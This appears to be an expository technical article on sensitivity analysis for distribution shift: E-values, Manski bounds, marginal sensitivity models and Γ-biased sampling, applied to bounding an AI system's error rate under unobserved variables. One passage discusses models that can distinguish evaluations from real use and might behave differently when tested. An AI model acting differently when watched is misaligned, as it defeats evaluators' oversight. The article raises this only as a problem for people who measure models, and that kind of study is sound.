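# Bounding how much an AI system's behaviour could shift because of variables it never observed

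## What is being bounded, and what counts as unobserved?

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the population of cases used to train and test a model and the population it is later used on. A test score describes only the population that supplied the test cases, so a model that errs on 10% of records from one group of hospitals may do better or worse in another. Most research tries to estimate the difference from changes that appear in the data, but some changes do not appear there. The new patients may take a medicine that no form records, or the people who judge the model's answers may apply different standards from the people who labelled the test set. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, has a family of methods for this situation, called sensitivity analysis. These methods assume a limit on the strength of the missing variable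 and compute the worst result that the limit allows.

Let f be the model, X the recorded inputs and Y the outcome that f should predict, or the verdict of whoever judges its output. The source distribution P is the population that supplied the training or test data, and the target distribution Q is the population on which the system will run. The unobserved variable U is anything that affects Y or the behaviour of f but is missing from the data that analysts use to predict that behaviour. A loss ℓ scores each case, say 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The aim is to bound the average loss in the target, E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. The same reasoning covers other averages, such as the share of patients an assistant sends to hospital. The analyst has both X and Y from the source but at most X from the target, because nobody has yet labelled the target cases.

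### Changes that show in the inputs

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for each input stays the same: P(X) ≠ Q(X), but P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X). *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on data from sunny days. Rain and snow are new to the detector, but what counts as a car hasn't changed.

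The standard correction is importance weighting, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits to work by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000. It counts each source case w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) times, where w is the density ratio: how many times more common that input is in the target than in the source. The weighted source average then equals the target average:

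E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[w(X) · ℓ].

Suppose a model errs on 4% of short messages and 20% of long ones, and that long messages make up 20% of the source and 50% of the target. The source error is 7.2%. Long messages get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and short ones 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the weighted error is 12%. This equals the target error if covariate shift is the only difference between source and target.

The correction also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the target also occurs in the source. If the new clinic sends voice transcripts and the old one never did, the density ratio for transcripts is infinite and the source has no transcripts to reweight. When overlap barely holds, a few cases with enormous weights can dominate the estimate. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation* notes that much existing work assumes that the ratio has an upper bound or is known exactly. *A Short Survey on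 Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes an older compromise that raises the ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the result steadier but gives up part of the correction.

Reweighting doesn't help when the distribution of outcomes changes for the same recorded input, so that P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X). This is conditional shift, which many researchers call concept drift. If long messages are harder at the new clinic than at the old one, changing the weight on "long" can't fix the estimate, because the 20% figure for long messages is out of date.

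### How a hidden variable changes the outcome at the same input

A change in U can produce a conditional shift without any change in how the world works. The simplest diagram of this has two arrows:

X ← U → Y

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, illustrate it with a model that predicts which households receive food stamps. A state's economic policies may influence both household income, which is in the data, and receipt of the stamps, while the policies themselves are not in the data. An analyst who has only X gets a blend over the values of U:

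P(Y | X) = Σ_u P(Y | X, U = u) · P(U = u | X).

If U = 1 becomes more common, P(U = u | X) changes and the blend changes with it, even if P(Y | X, U = u) stays the same. Barboza and colleagues prove a version of this for a confounder, a variable that influences both the feature and the outcome. In their medical example, with invented numbers, doctors treat 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of mildly ill ones. The treatment does nothing, and 30% of the severely ill and 90% of the mildly ill recover. In a source where half the patients are severely ill, 42% of treated patients and 78% of untreated ones recover. In a target where 10% are severely ill, about 72% and 88% do. The disease, the treatment and the doctors' habits are the same in both, but a model that learned the source frequencies badly underestimates treated patients' recovery rate in the target.

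This shift is detectable because the share of treated patients falls from 50% to 26%. An analyst who noticed this and reweighted by treatment would forecast 69% recovery for the whole target population, but the true figure is 84%.

Reddy and colleagues point out that the joint behaviour of X and Y at each value of U stays constant here, but nobody can exploit this without U in the data. In their simulation, Y rises with X within every environment, yet a regression on X alone, fitted to the pooled environments, learns a negative slope.

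Treatment in the medical case is a spurious feature, one that predicts the outcome in the source through a link that need not hold in the target. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, break the predictive power of such a feature S into its parts:

P(Y | S) = Σ_u P(Y | U = u) · P(U = u | S).

U can be inferred from S, and U predicts Y. Tan and colleagues study text from several institutions, with the institution as U. In one of their examples, a clinic first contributes notes that researchers picked because they were likely to mention substance abuse, and later contributes ordinary notes. The clinic's characteristic phrasing still identifies it, but substance abuse is now much rarer in its notes, so the model overestimates it. Tan and colleagues assume that the institution is recorded during training. They write that identifying such a shift is intractable if U is entirely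 hidden and has no proxy.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A network could identify which of the two systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking images by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The drop in Indiana could have had other causes, so an experiment in which the researchers set the pneumonia rates themselves provides stronger evidence. When the rates at the two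 training hospitals were equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from those hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, its AUC rose on images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

Language models pick up such links too. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence structure. Accuracy was 0.92 to 0.94 on the trained wording, and it fell by 0.41 to 0.54 when the same fact appeared in another area's sentence structure. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the structure barely lowered the score. The researchers built a perfect correlation into the training set, so the experiment shows that models will use such a link but gives little evidence of how many natural ones they use. On an ordinary sentiment dataset,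 the off-the-shelf OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on reworded prompts fell by 0.37 when the structure came from another area, while Llama-4-Maverick's did not fall.

### Where the missing variable sits

The effect of a change in U depends on whether U reaches the model. A fixed model gives the same output for the same full input, or the same distribution of outputs if it samples at random. The full input includes more than the prompt. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models on identical prompts, always taking the most probable next word, and varied only the type and number of processors and how many prompts ran together. The resulting rounding differences changed some answers. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across twelve such set-ups. On a different mathematics benchmark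 it was about 1 point, and with 32-bit arithmetic the variation nearly vanished. An evaluator who wants to treat the model as fixed should therefore hold the serving set-up fixed too, or count it as part of U.

U may lie outside the input. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, mention the attributes of the people who wrote or labelled a text. A variable that never reaches the model cannot change its outputs at a given input, but it can change the mix of inputs and the correctness or consequences of the outputs. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 6,822 posts rated for toxicity both by members of the group that each post concerned and by outsiders, and the two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts. A moderation filter can therefore pass a test that uses outsiders' labels and, with the same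 outputs, fail one that uses insiders' labels. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since each post had only three raters from each side and agreement among raters was moderate at best. But the two groups' ratings differed by more than chance would explain. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders to posts about women and lower ones to posts about Asians.

Information can also be present in the raw input but lost before the analysis. Analysts rarely compute density ratios on raw text. They use a representation h(X), such as counts of words by category or a vector from a smaller language model, and Lin and colleagues count whatever h(X) drops as unobserved, even though any human reader could see it. They compare a set of competition mathematics problems with altered versions that look similar but need different reasoning. Most of the representations they tried, including one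 from the older language model BERT, showed almost no difference between the two sets. If f works only from h(X), two problems with the same h(X) get the same output, and only its correctness can differ. If f reads the whole text, as GPT-4.1 did in their experiment, its answers can differ as well. Trying a more detailed representation takes little effort, because the raw inputs are on file and can be encoded again.

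The most troublesome variables for a safety evaluation are those that the model can see but its evaluators did not record, because the model's actions can then change while the recorded case looks the same. For example, a hospital might log symptoms and advice but not how the patient talks. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote clinical cases to make the tone colourful (more emotional or colloquial) or hesitant, or to swap or remove the patient's gender. GPT-4o matched physicians' majority advice on 91.7% of the original cases, and the colourful tone alone lowered this by 10.11 percentage points. They repeated the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority advice had not changed after rewriting. DeepSeek-R1-32B still lost 14.2 points on average and GPT-4o lost 3.6, while the physicians' own accuracy rose by 0.8, which largely answers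 the objection that the rewriting altered the medical facts. A language model produced the rewrites, though, so real patients' tone may have a larger or smaller effect.

Another such variable is whether the model is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models transcripts of evaluations and of real use and asked which was which. The models achieved AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89. These scores measure how well the models can tell the two apart, but not whether they behave differently as a result. If a model does, the evaluator has an overlap problem, because every source case is a test and no target case is. To the extent that the model can tell them apart, the source contains no examples of how it behaves outside tests.

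### From 10% to 20% with the same inputs

For example, a model might give advice on patients' messages, with U = 1 for patients who take an unmentioned medicine that makes the usual advice wrong. Its error rate is 5% when U = 0 and 30% when U = 1. In the source, 20% of patients take the medicine, so the overall error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. In the target, 60% take it, so the error is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%. The messages have the same distribution in both populations, so the density ratio on X is 1 everywhere and importance weighting still gives 10%. The correct weights are 3 for patients on the medicine and 0.5 for the others, but applying them requires knowing which patients take it.

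A larger test set does not help. A thousand cases fix the source error to within about two points either way and a million to within 0.06, and each time the figure they close in on is 10%. That figure fits many possible worlds:

| Error when U = 0 | Error when U = 1 | Source error (20% have U = 1) | Target error (60% have U = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
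| 5% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 0% | 50% | 10% | 30% |

If the errors follow the same pattern across messages in each row, all four worlds produce the same source records and target messages, and differ only in a column that nobody filled in.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, even perfect knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs is not enough to identify an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy unless assumptions about the shift determine a single Q(Y | X). *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a matching example for learning, in which no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data can settle which of two features to rely on, because the candidate targets differ only in their labels. The first paper also proposes a practical estimator. It sets a threshold on the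 model's confidence so that the share of source cases below it equals the source error, then takes the share of target cases below it as the estimated target error. On the paper's benchmarks, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, but those benchmarks contain shifts that affect the model's confidence. In the example above, confidence depends only on the message, and the messages have not changed, so the estimator would still estimate the error at 10%.

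A bound therefore needs assumptions from outside the data. Lin and colleagues apply the two assumptions behind importance weighting to X and U together. The expected loss at each combination of X and U must be the same in both populations, and every combination in the target must also occur in the source. The first assumption is weak, since anything else that changed can count as part of U. The second, overlap, is stronger, and nobody can check it for a variable they do not have. Overlap fails, for example, if the medicine came on the market after the test, because the source then contains no patient who takes it.

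Even then the hidden density ratio could be any finite number, and the worst case could be close to 100% error. Limiting that ratio gives a tighter bound. If no combination of X and U is more than three times as common in the target as in the source, the target error cannot exceed three times 10%, the 30% in the bottom row of the table. Someone has to choose this limit of three, called a sensitivity parameter, because the source data are the same in all four rows and so cannot determine it.

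## How does causal inference bound the influence of a variable nobody measured?

Scientists needed a limit of this kind in the 1950s, when they argued over whether smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers got the disease far more often than nonsmokers, but nobody had assigned people at random to smoke. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, including things nobody measures. Without it, a confounder might account for the whole difference. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that certain genes could make people more inclined to smoke and more prone to cancer.

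In 1959, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, replied that the excess risk among cigarette smokers was too large for such an indirect link to explain. Suppose that smoking is harmless and a gene U does all the damage. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and p₀ the share of nonsmokers, and let r₁ and r₀ be the cancer risks with and without it. The relative risk, meaning smokers' risk divided by nonsmokers' risk, is then

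RR = [r₀ + (r₁ − r₀)p₁] / [r₀ + (r₁ − r₀)p₀].

The r₀ term in both the numerator and denominator pulls the ratio towards 1, so RR cannot exceed p₁/p₀. It cannot exceed r₁/r₀ either, because smokers' risk is at most r₁ and nonsmokers' risk is at least r₀. The gene must therefore be linked to smoking, and to cancer, at least as strongly as smoking is linked to cancer. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014) calls this the classical Cornfield condition.

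If smokers have nine times the risk, for example, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers to explain the whole difference. If more than one in nine nonsmokers carries it, that's impossible, because more than 100% of smokers would have to carry it. After this argument, a sceptic had to propose a gene that was strong enough, not just point out that one might exist.

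### The E-value

The 1959 calculation relies on three simplifications, which Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, remove. It treats U as a single yes-or-no variable, it assumes that U and the exposure do not modify each other's effects, and it asks only whether U could explain the association away completely. Their replacement has two sensitivity parameters. RR_AU is the largest ratio between how common any category of U is among exposed people and how common it is among unexposed people. RR_UY is the largest ratio between the risks in any two categories of U, within either group. The true relative risk then satisfies

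RR_true ≥ RR_observed ÷ [RR_AU × RR_UY / (RR_AU + RR_UY − 1)].

Both parameters are maxima, so they limit every category of U rather than an average across them. In one of the paper's examples, the observed relative risk is 2.1, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 3.1. A confounder with both parameters at 2 could lower the estimate no further than 1.58, with an interval of 1.05 to 2.33. One with parameters of 2.5 and 3.5 could lower it to 1.20, and the interval would then include 1, the value for no effect. The inequality is sharp, meaning no tighter one is valid. For any pair of parameters, Ding and VanderWeele can construct a confounder that reaches the limit.

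If the two parameters are equal, the smallest value that could explain away the whole association is

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

VanderWeele and Ding named this the E-value in 2017. For RR = 2 it is 3.41. For a ninefold risk it is about 17.5, so a confounder can meet Cornfield's condition and still be too weak to explain the whole risk. A gene with both ratios at 9, for example, could produce a relative risk of at most 4.8.

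The phrase "without assumptions" in Ding and VanderWeele's title applies to calculating how strong U would have to be, which requires no assumptions about U. To conclude that the true relative risk is at least 1.58, an analyst has to assume that U is no stronger than the chosen parameters.

Barboza and colleagues' invented patients are a useful test case because their treatment is known to do nothing. An analyst who has no record of severity sees 42% of treated patients and 78% of untreated ones recover, and may conclude that the treatment lowers recovery by 36 percentage points. The relative risk of not recovering is 58/22, or 2.64, which gives an E-value of 4.71. Severe illness is four times as common among the treated and raises the risk of not recovering sevenfold, so its bounding factor is 4 × 7 / (4 + 7 − 1) = 2.8. Because this exceeds the observed relative risk of 2.64, severity is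 enough to explain away the apparent harm.

One of severity's two ratios, 4, is nevertheless below the E-value of 4.71. A confounder can have one ratio below the E-value if the other is large enough to compensate, so only the larger ratio has to reach it. Someone who required both ratios to exceed the E-value would wrongly dismiss severity.

In 2019, John Ioannidis and two colleagues objected that the E-value only transforms the effect estimate and so adds no information, and that there is no general rule for how large an E-value is large enough. VanderWeele, Maya Mathur and Ding replied that readers should judge an E-value in the context of the study, including the confounders it has already adjusted for, and not against a universal cutoff. The critics are right that the E-value is only a transformation, so two studies with the same relative risk have the same E-value even if one adjusted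 for twenty confounders and the other for none. But it can still help a reader who has a particular confounder in mind and would otherwise have to work out how strong that confounder must be to explain away a relative risk of 2. The E-value becomes misleading when a paper reports it without a candidate confounder to compare it with.

### Assuming nothing about U

An E-value tells the analyst how strong U would have to be, but many decisions need a range for the effect itself. The economist Charles Manski published the simplest such range in 1990. Let A = 1 for treated people and 0 for untreated ones, and let Y(1) and Y(0) be a person's outcomes with and without treatment, only one of which ever happens. The average outcome if everyone took the treatment is

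E[Y(1)] = P(A = 1) · E[Y | A = 1] + P(A = 0) · E[Y(1) | A = 0].

The data supply everything except the last term, the outcome that untreated people would have had with treatment. If outcomes must lie between 0 and 1, so must this term, and putting in 0 and then 1 gives the lowest and highest possible values. For the invented patients, the recovery rate would be between 21% and 71% if everyone were treated, and between 39% and 89% if no one were. The effect of treatment is therefore between −68 and +32 percentage points.

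The analyst supplies only the range of possible outcomes. The resulting bounds are sharp, since either end would be the true effect if all the unseen outcomes were at their extremes. But for an outcome between 0 and 1, the range for the effect always has a width of exactly 1 and includes zero, so it can never show whether a treatment helps or harms. For an outcome without a natural maximum, such as income, there is no bound.

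### Limiting the odds of treatment

A narrower range requires a limit on U. The two most widely used models limit how much U can change a person's odds of treatment, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Paul Rosenbaum's model, from 1987, compares two people with the same recorded X and different values of U:

1/Γ ≤ odds(A = 1 | x, u₁) / odds(A = 1 | x, u₂) ≤ Γ.

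Zhiqiang Tan's marginal sensitivity model, from 2006, compares one person's odds with the odds for everybody who has the same X:

1/Γ ≤ odds(A = 1 | x) / odds(A = 1 | x, u) ≤ Γ.

The analyst has to supply Γ in both models. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding in either, but any larger value means different things in the two. Among the invented patients, the odds of treatment are 1 overall, 4 for the severely ill and 1/4 for the mildly ill. Tan's Γ is therefore 4 and Rosenbaum's is 16. According to *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (Zhang and Zhao, 2022), Rosenbaum's version is particularly convenient for studies that match treated people with similar untreated ones.

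Under Tan's model, the worst case is a matter of reweighting. Write e(x) for the probability of treatment given X, and e(x, u) for the probability given both X and U. If the analyst knew U, weighting each treated person by h = e(x)/e(x, u) would make the treated group represent everyone with the same X. Without U, the weights are unknown, but the model confines them:

(1 − 1/Γ)e(x) + 1/Γ ≤ h ≤ Γ − (Γ − 1)e(x).

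The weights must also average 1 among treated people with the same X. To get the highest possible average outcome, the analyst gives the largest allowed weight to the people with the highest outcomes and the smallest to the rest. For the weights to average 1, the largest weight must go to the top 1/(1 + Γ) of these people.

With Γ = 4 and half the patients treated, the weights are 2.5 and 0.625, and 20% of the treated get the larger one. The recovery rate with treatment is highest if all of that 20% recovered, along with another 22% who get the smaller weight. That rate is 0.20 × 2.5 + 0.22 × 0.625, or 64%. The lowest possible rate is 26%. The same calculation gives a range of 49% to 86% for the untreated, so the treatment effect lies between −60 and +15 percentage points.

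Zhang and Zhao report, from work by Jacob Dorn and Kevin Guo, that these bounds are sharp. Their sharpness depends on requiring the weights to average 1. If the analyst ignored this requirement and gave every recovered patient the top weight, the recovery rate would come out at 105%. Zhang and Zhao note that an earlier method for Tan's model did not require the weights to average 1 at each X, and Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis*, describe the earlier bounds as too conservative.

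A sharp range can still exclude the true effect if the chosen Γ is too small. An analyst who judged Γ = 2 plausible would get a range of about −52 to −10 points, which is just as sharp but leaves out the true effect of zero. Many analysts therefore work backwards and report the smallest Γ at which the range includes zero, which is 2.64 for these patients. Frauen and colleagues did this for a ban on gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. They estimated the ban's direct effect on the growth of cases, the part not due to reduced mobility, and found that it stayed negative for all Γ below 6. Their Γ covers only hidden causes shared by the ban and mobility, such as people's willingness to comply. The result also depends on their assumption that mobility and case growth share no hidden causes.

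Both models set a bound that must hold for every individual, so one unusual kind of person can determine Γ. Zhang and Zhao simulate a job training programme in which hidden motivation hardly affects enrolment among people with little free time and strongly affects it among people with plenty. The few extreme cases raise Γ to 19, though motivation matters much less for most people. Γ can be infinite even when confounding is weak. If U follows a bell curve and shifts the log-odds of treatment, a few people can have arbitrarily extreme values of U, so no finite Γ covers everyone.

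Zhang and Zhao instead limit the average of h² among the treated. In their simulation, this gave a much tighter lower bound than the worst-case model when each model's parameter was set to its true value. They prove that their bounds on the average outcome with treatment, and on the average outcome without it, are sharp. The resulting bound on the difference between the two averages may not be sharp, because one hidden variable might be unable to produce both extremes at once. Which kind of limit to use depends partly on what the analyst knows. *Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies* (Huang, Soriano and Pimentel, 2024) recommends the marginal model to researchers who can reason about the most confounded person, and a limit on variance to those who can reason about the average one.

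### Limiting the share of variation that U explains

Economists and social scientists usually call this problem omitted variable bias. They regress the outcome on the treatment and the recorded variables, and ask how much the treatment's coefficient would change if the regression also included U. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett bounded this change for linear regression in 2020. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extended the result to flexible machine-learning models and to many other quantities, including the effect of a policy that changes the distribution of recorded variables. Lin and colleagues have since applied omitted variable bounds to language models.

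In the simplest version, the treatment has the same effect on everyone, and

|bias| ≤ S × √( R²_Y × R²_A / (1 − R²_A) ).

R²_A is the share of the remaining variation in treatment that U explains after accounting for X. R²_Y is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that U explains after accounting for both X and the treatment. The analyst supplies limits on these two shares. S is calculated from the data as the leftover standard deviation of the outcome divided by that of the treatment. An analyst who has no idea how strongly U affects the outcome can set R²_Y to 1, and then only R²_A needs a limit.

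Chernozhukov and colleagues (2022) apply this to 401(k) plans, which are American employer-sponsored retirement savings accounts. Eligibility is associated with an extra $9,051 in financial assets, but firms that offer the plans may differ from other firms in ways that are not recorded in the data. If these differences explain at most 4% of the leftover variation in assets and 3% of that in eligibility, the bias is at most $4,153, and the effect lies between $4,898 and $13,204. Even with shares of 5% and 10%, the lower bound would stay above zero. These figures exclude sampling error, for which the method adds a further margin.

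The exact bias has one more factor, the correlation between the errors that omitting U causes on the outcome side and on the treatment side. The bound sets this correlation to its maximum of 1, but it can be zero even when U is as strong as possible. In an example from Chernozhukov and colleagues, the treatment equals U² and the outcome equals the treatment's effect plus U, where U follows a bell curve centred on zero. U then accounts for all the leftover variation in both, yet omitting it causes no bias, because U and U² are uncorrelated. The bound therefore assumes that U causes almost as much bias as its strength allows. Analysts can choose a smaller correlation, but they would have to defend that choice too.

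For the invented patients, severity explains 36% of the variation in treatment and 28% of the leftover variation in recovery, and S is 0.91. The bias is then at most 36 points, which is the bias that severity causes, and the effect lies between −72 and 0. The true effect is 0, the upper end of this range. The lower end is impossible because Manski's bounds show that the effect cannot be below −68. The formula is not sharp here because it does not use the fact that recovery is a yes-or-no outcome. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that it is sharp when the leftover variation in treatment and outcome follows a bell curve with constant spread, and say that in other cases the data may rule out part of the range.

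When treatment effects differ between people, the treatment side of the formula changes slightly. For the average effect of a yes-or-no treatment, the analyst limits how much U improves the average precision (one divided by the variance) of treatment predictions. For the average effect on the treated, the analyst limits the change in the average odds of treatment.

Chernozhukov and colleagues argue from this that Tan's model assumes more than it needs to, because the bias depends only on averages and a limit on every individual is stronger than that. A researcher who already has a Γ in mind can convert it. For the average effect, Tan's limit implies that

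R²_A / (1 − R²_A) ≤ (Γ − 1)² / Γ,

and the data can tighten this further. With Γ = 4, the formula alone allows R²_A to be as high as 69%, while adding the treatment rate of the invented patients lowers the cap to 36%, the true figure. The conversion does not work in reverse, since a small R² is compatible with an infinite Γ. The argument also doesn't make the average version better for every purpose. It protects an average over the population, and someone who needs a guarantee for each value of X still has to limit the confounding at each one.

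### Hidden confounding as a shift in U

None of these methods mentions a second population, but each of them can be read as a statement about one. Frauen, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *A Neural Framework for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis*, show this by writing out two distributions. The outcomes of people who in fact received treatment a are distributed as

P(y | x, a) = ∫ P(y | x, u, a) · P(u | x, a) du,

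while the outcomes that would follow if everyone received it are distributed as

P(Y(a) = y | x) = ∫ P(y | x, u, a) · P(u | x) du.

The two lines differ only in the distribution of U. Among people with the same X, the first line uses the distribution for those who got the treatment, and the second uses the distribution for everyone. Confounding is the gap between P(u | x, a) and P(u | x), and a sensitivity model limits the size of that gap. Frauen and colleagues prove that Rosenbaum's and Tan's models both have this form. The outcomes at each x, u and a must be the same in both lines, which holds if X and U together include every confounder.

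Giving everyone the treatment does not change anybody's U. In *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026) explain that U influences treatment and not the other way round, so the intervention only breaks the link between them. The shift is between a selected group and the population it came from. Javurek and colleagues use this description to train a neural network that estimates the bounds for a new dataset in a single pass, whereas earlier methods need a new calculation for each dataset and each Γ.

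By Bayes' rule, the weights in Tan's model turn out to be density ratios of U:

e(x) / e(x, u) = P(u | x) / P(u | x, A = 1).

Severely ill patients make up 50% of all patients and 80% of the treated, a ratio of 0.625. Mildly ill patients make up 50% and 20%, a ratio of 2.5. Reweighting the treated patients' outcomes by these ratios gives 0.625 × 0.8 × 30% + 2.5 × 0.2 × 90% = 60%, the correct recovery rate if everyone were treated. Importance weighting uses the same calculation for recorded inputs, but here nobody recorded the variable.

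The same approach applies to an AI system if the source distribution P takes the place of the treated group and the target distribution Q takes the place of the full population. The outcome depends on X and U in the same way under both, but the distribution of U at each X changes from P(U | X) to Q(U | X). In the advice model example, an analyst who doesn't know who takes the unmentioned medicine can limit the density ratios of U and search for the worst weights, as in Tan's model. Huang and colleagues note that their framework for treatment effects extends to questions about other populations and to surveys that some people do not answer.

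The two uses guard against different mistakes. Hidden confounding threatens a study's internal validity (whether its answer is right for the people in it). The estimate of a 36-point harm was wrong even for the patients who supplied the data. A hidden shift between test and use threatens external validity (whether an answer that is right for one population holds in another). The advice model's error rate was correct for the source, so sampling the source better, which is the counterpart of running a randomized trial, would not have revealed the higher rate in the target.

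Moving to a new population also removes some information. Treated patients are part of the whole population, so U in the whole population cannot be entirely unlike U among the treated. The density ratio cannot fall below e(x), the share of people with that X who were treated, and Zhang and Zhao include this floor as a constraint in their model. This floor is also why Manski's bounds narrow the recovery rate at all, since half of the patients took the treatment. A target population may contain no cases from the source, and then there is no such floor. That is why the advice model's worst case had no useful limit until someone assumed one.

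## How does a limit on hidden selection become a worst-case error rate?

The advice model's error rate doubled because an unrecorded medicine was more common in the target than in the source. To bound such a change in advance, an analyst has to turn a limit on U into a limit on the error rate. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022; last revised June 2026) does this by treating the source as a biased sample from the target.

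### Selection with a limited hidden part

Suppose that every target case has some chance of entering the source data, and write S = 1 for the cases that do. In a trial that relies on volunteers, for example, the target is all patients and S = 1 for those who sign up. Volunteers may differ from other patients in their age, which is on file, and in their motivation, which is not. Conditional Γ-biased sampling requires that, for every x and y,

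1/Γ ≤ P(S = 1 | X = x) / P(S = 1 | X = x, Y = y) ≤ Γ.

The limit applies only among people with the same recorded inputs X, so the inputs themselves can affect selection by any amount. For example, sixty-year-olds may be ten times as likely to volunteer as thirty-year-olds. But if 30% of sixty-year-olds volunteer and Γ = 2, those who will later do badly must volunteer at a rate between 15% and 60%.

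The definition uses Y rather than U, but if selection depends only on X and U, any limit that holds for U also holds for Y. This is because the chance of selection at a given value of Y is then an average of the chances at different values of U, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them.

Bayes' rule turns the limit on selection into a limit on the density ratio. Among cases with the same x, the source contains each outcome in proportion to its frequency in the target times its chance of selection:

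P(y | x) = Q(y | x) · P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x).

Rearranging gives

Q(y | x) / P(y | x) = P(S = 1 | x) / P(S = 1 | x, y),

which is the ratio in the definition. So no outcome can be more than Γ times as common, or less than 1/Γ times as common, in the target as in the source at the same recorded input.

Sahoo and colleagues also prove the converse, that any target that respects this limit could have produced the source through such sampling, as long as the ratio P(x)/Q(x) has a finite upper bound. This matters for AI systems because the hospital that tested a model is rarely a literal sample of the hospitals that will use it. The two populations only have to differ by no more than such a selection could have made them differ, whether or not a selection took place.

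In Tan's closely related marginal sensitivity model, the bounds on the weights depend on the share of the population that gets the treatment, and approach 1/Γ and Γ as that share shrinks to zero. Conditional Γ-biased sampling therefore allows the same weights as Tan's model when the source is a vanishingly small share of the target, which suits a target that may contain none of the source cases.

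### The worst case at one input

If we weight all the source cases with the same x by their unknown density ratios, the weighted average of their losses is the target loss at x. Each weight must lie between 1/Γ and Γ, and the weights must average 1 because the outcomes' shares of the target cases at x must add up to 100%.

As in Tan's model, the worst case gives the largest weight, here Γ, to the cases with the largest losses and the smallest, 1/Γ, to all the others. In any other arrangement, some case would have room for more weight while a case with a smaller loss had weight to spare, and moving weight from the second to the first would raise the average. If s is the share of cases with the large weight, then

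Γ · s + (1/Γ) · (1 − s) = 1, so s = 1/(Γ + 1).

The cut-off is therefore the Γ/(Γ + 1) quantile of the losses. With Γ = 3, each case in the worst quarter gets a weight of 3, and every other case gets a weight of 1/3.

A yes-or-no error makes the calculation very short. Let e be the source error rate at x. If errors make up no more than 1/(Γ + 1) of the cases, they can all have weight Γ, and the target error is Γe. If errors are more common than that, they can't all have the top weight. But every correct answer can have the bottom weight, which leaves correct answers with a share of (1 − e)/Γ. The worst-case error is the smaller of the two results:

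min{ Γe, 1 − (1 − e)/Γ }.

Sahoo and colleagues use the same pair of limits in an example with two possible outcomes.

| Source error | Γ = 1.5 | Γ = 2 | Γ = 3 | Γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 3% | 10% |
| 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 91% |
| 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 94% |

The same reasoning in the other direction gives the best-case error, max{ e/Γ, 1 − Γ(1 − e) }. With Γ = 2, a source error of 10% means the target error is between 5% and 20%, and a source error of 40% means it is between 20% and 70%.

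The formula works for any yes-or-no behaviour, such as sending a patient to hospital or giving dangerous advice. Rare behaviours need care, because an observed rate of zero stays zero when multiplied by Γ. An evaluator who sees no dangerous advice in 1,000 tests can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 0.3%. With Γ = 5, the worst-case rate in the target is then about 1.5%. This figure assumes that whatever triggers the behaviour sometimes occurs in the tests, because no finite Γ is large enough to account for a trigger that never does.

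### The advice model again

Patients on the unmentioned medicine are three times as common in the target as in the source, so the smallest Γ that covers the shift in U is 3. With Γ = 3, the worst-case error rate is 30%, while the true error rate in the target is 20%.

The bound is higher than the true error rate because only part of the change in U carries over to the outcome. Errors became twice as common and correct answers slightly less common, so the density ratio of Y never exceeds 2. An analyst who knew that could set Γ = 2 and get a bound of exactly 20%. Someone who knows only how much the use of the medicine might change can't guarantee an error rate below 30%, because the target error would be 30% if the medicine accounted for every error.

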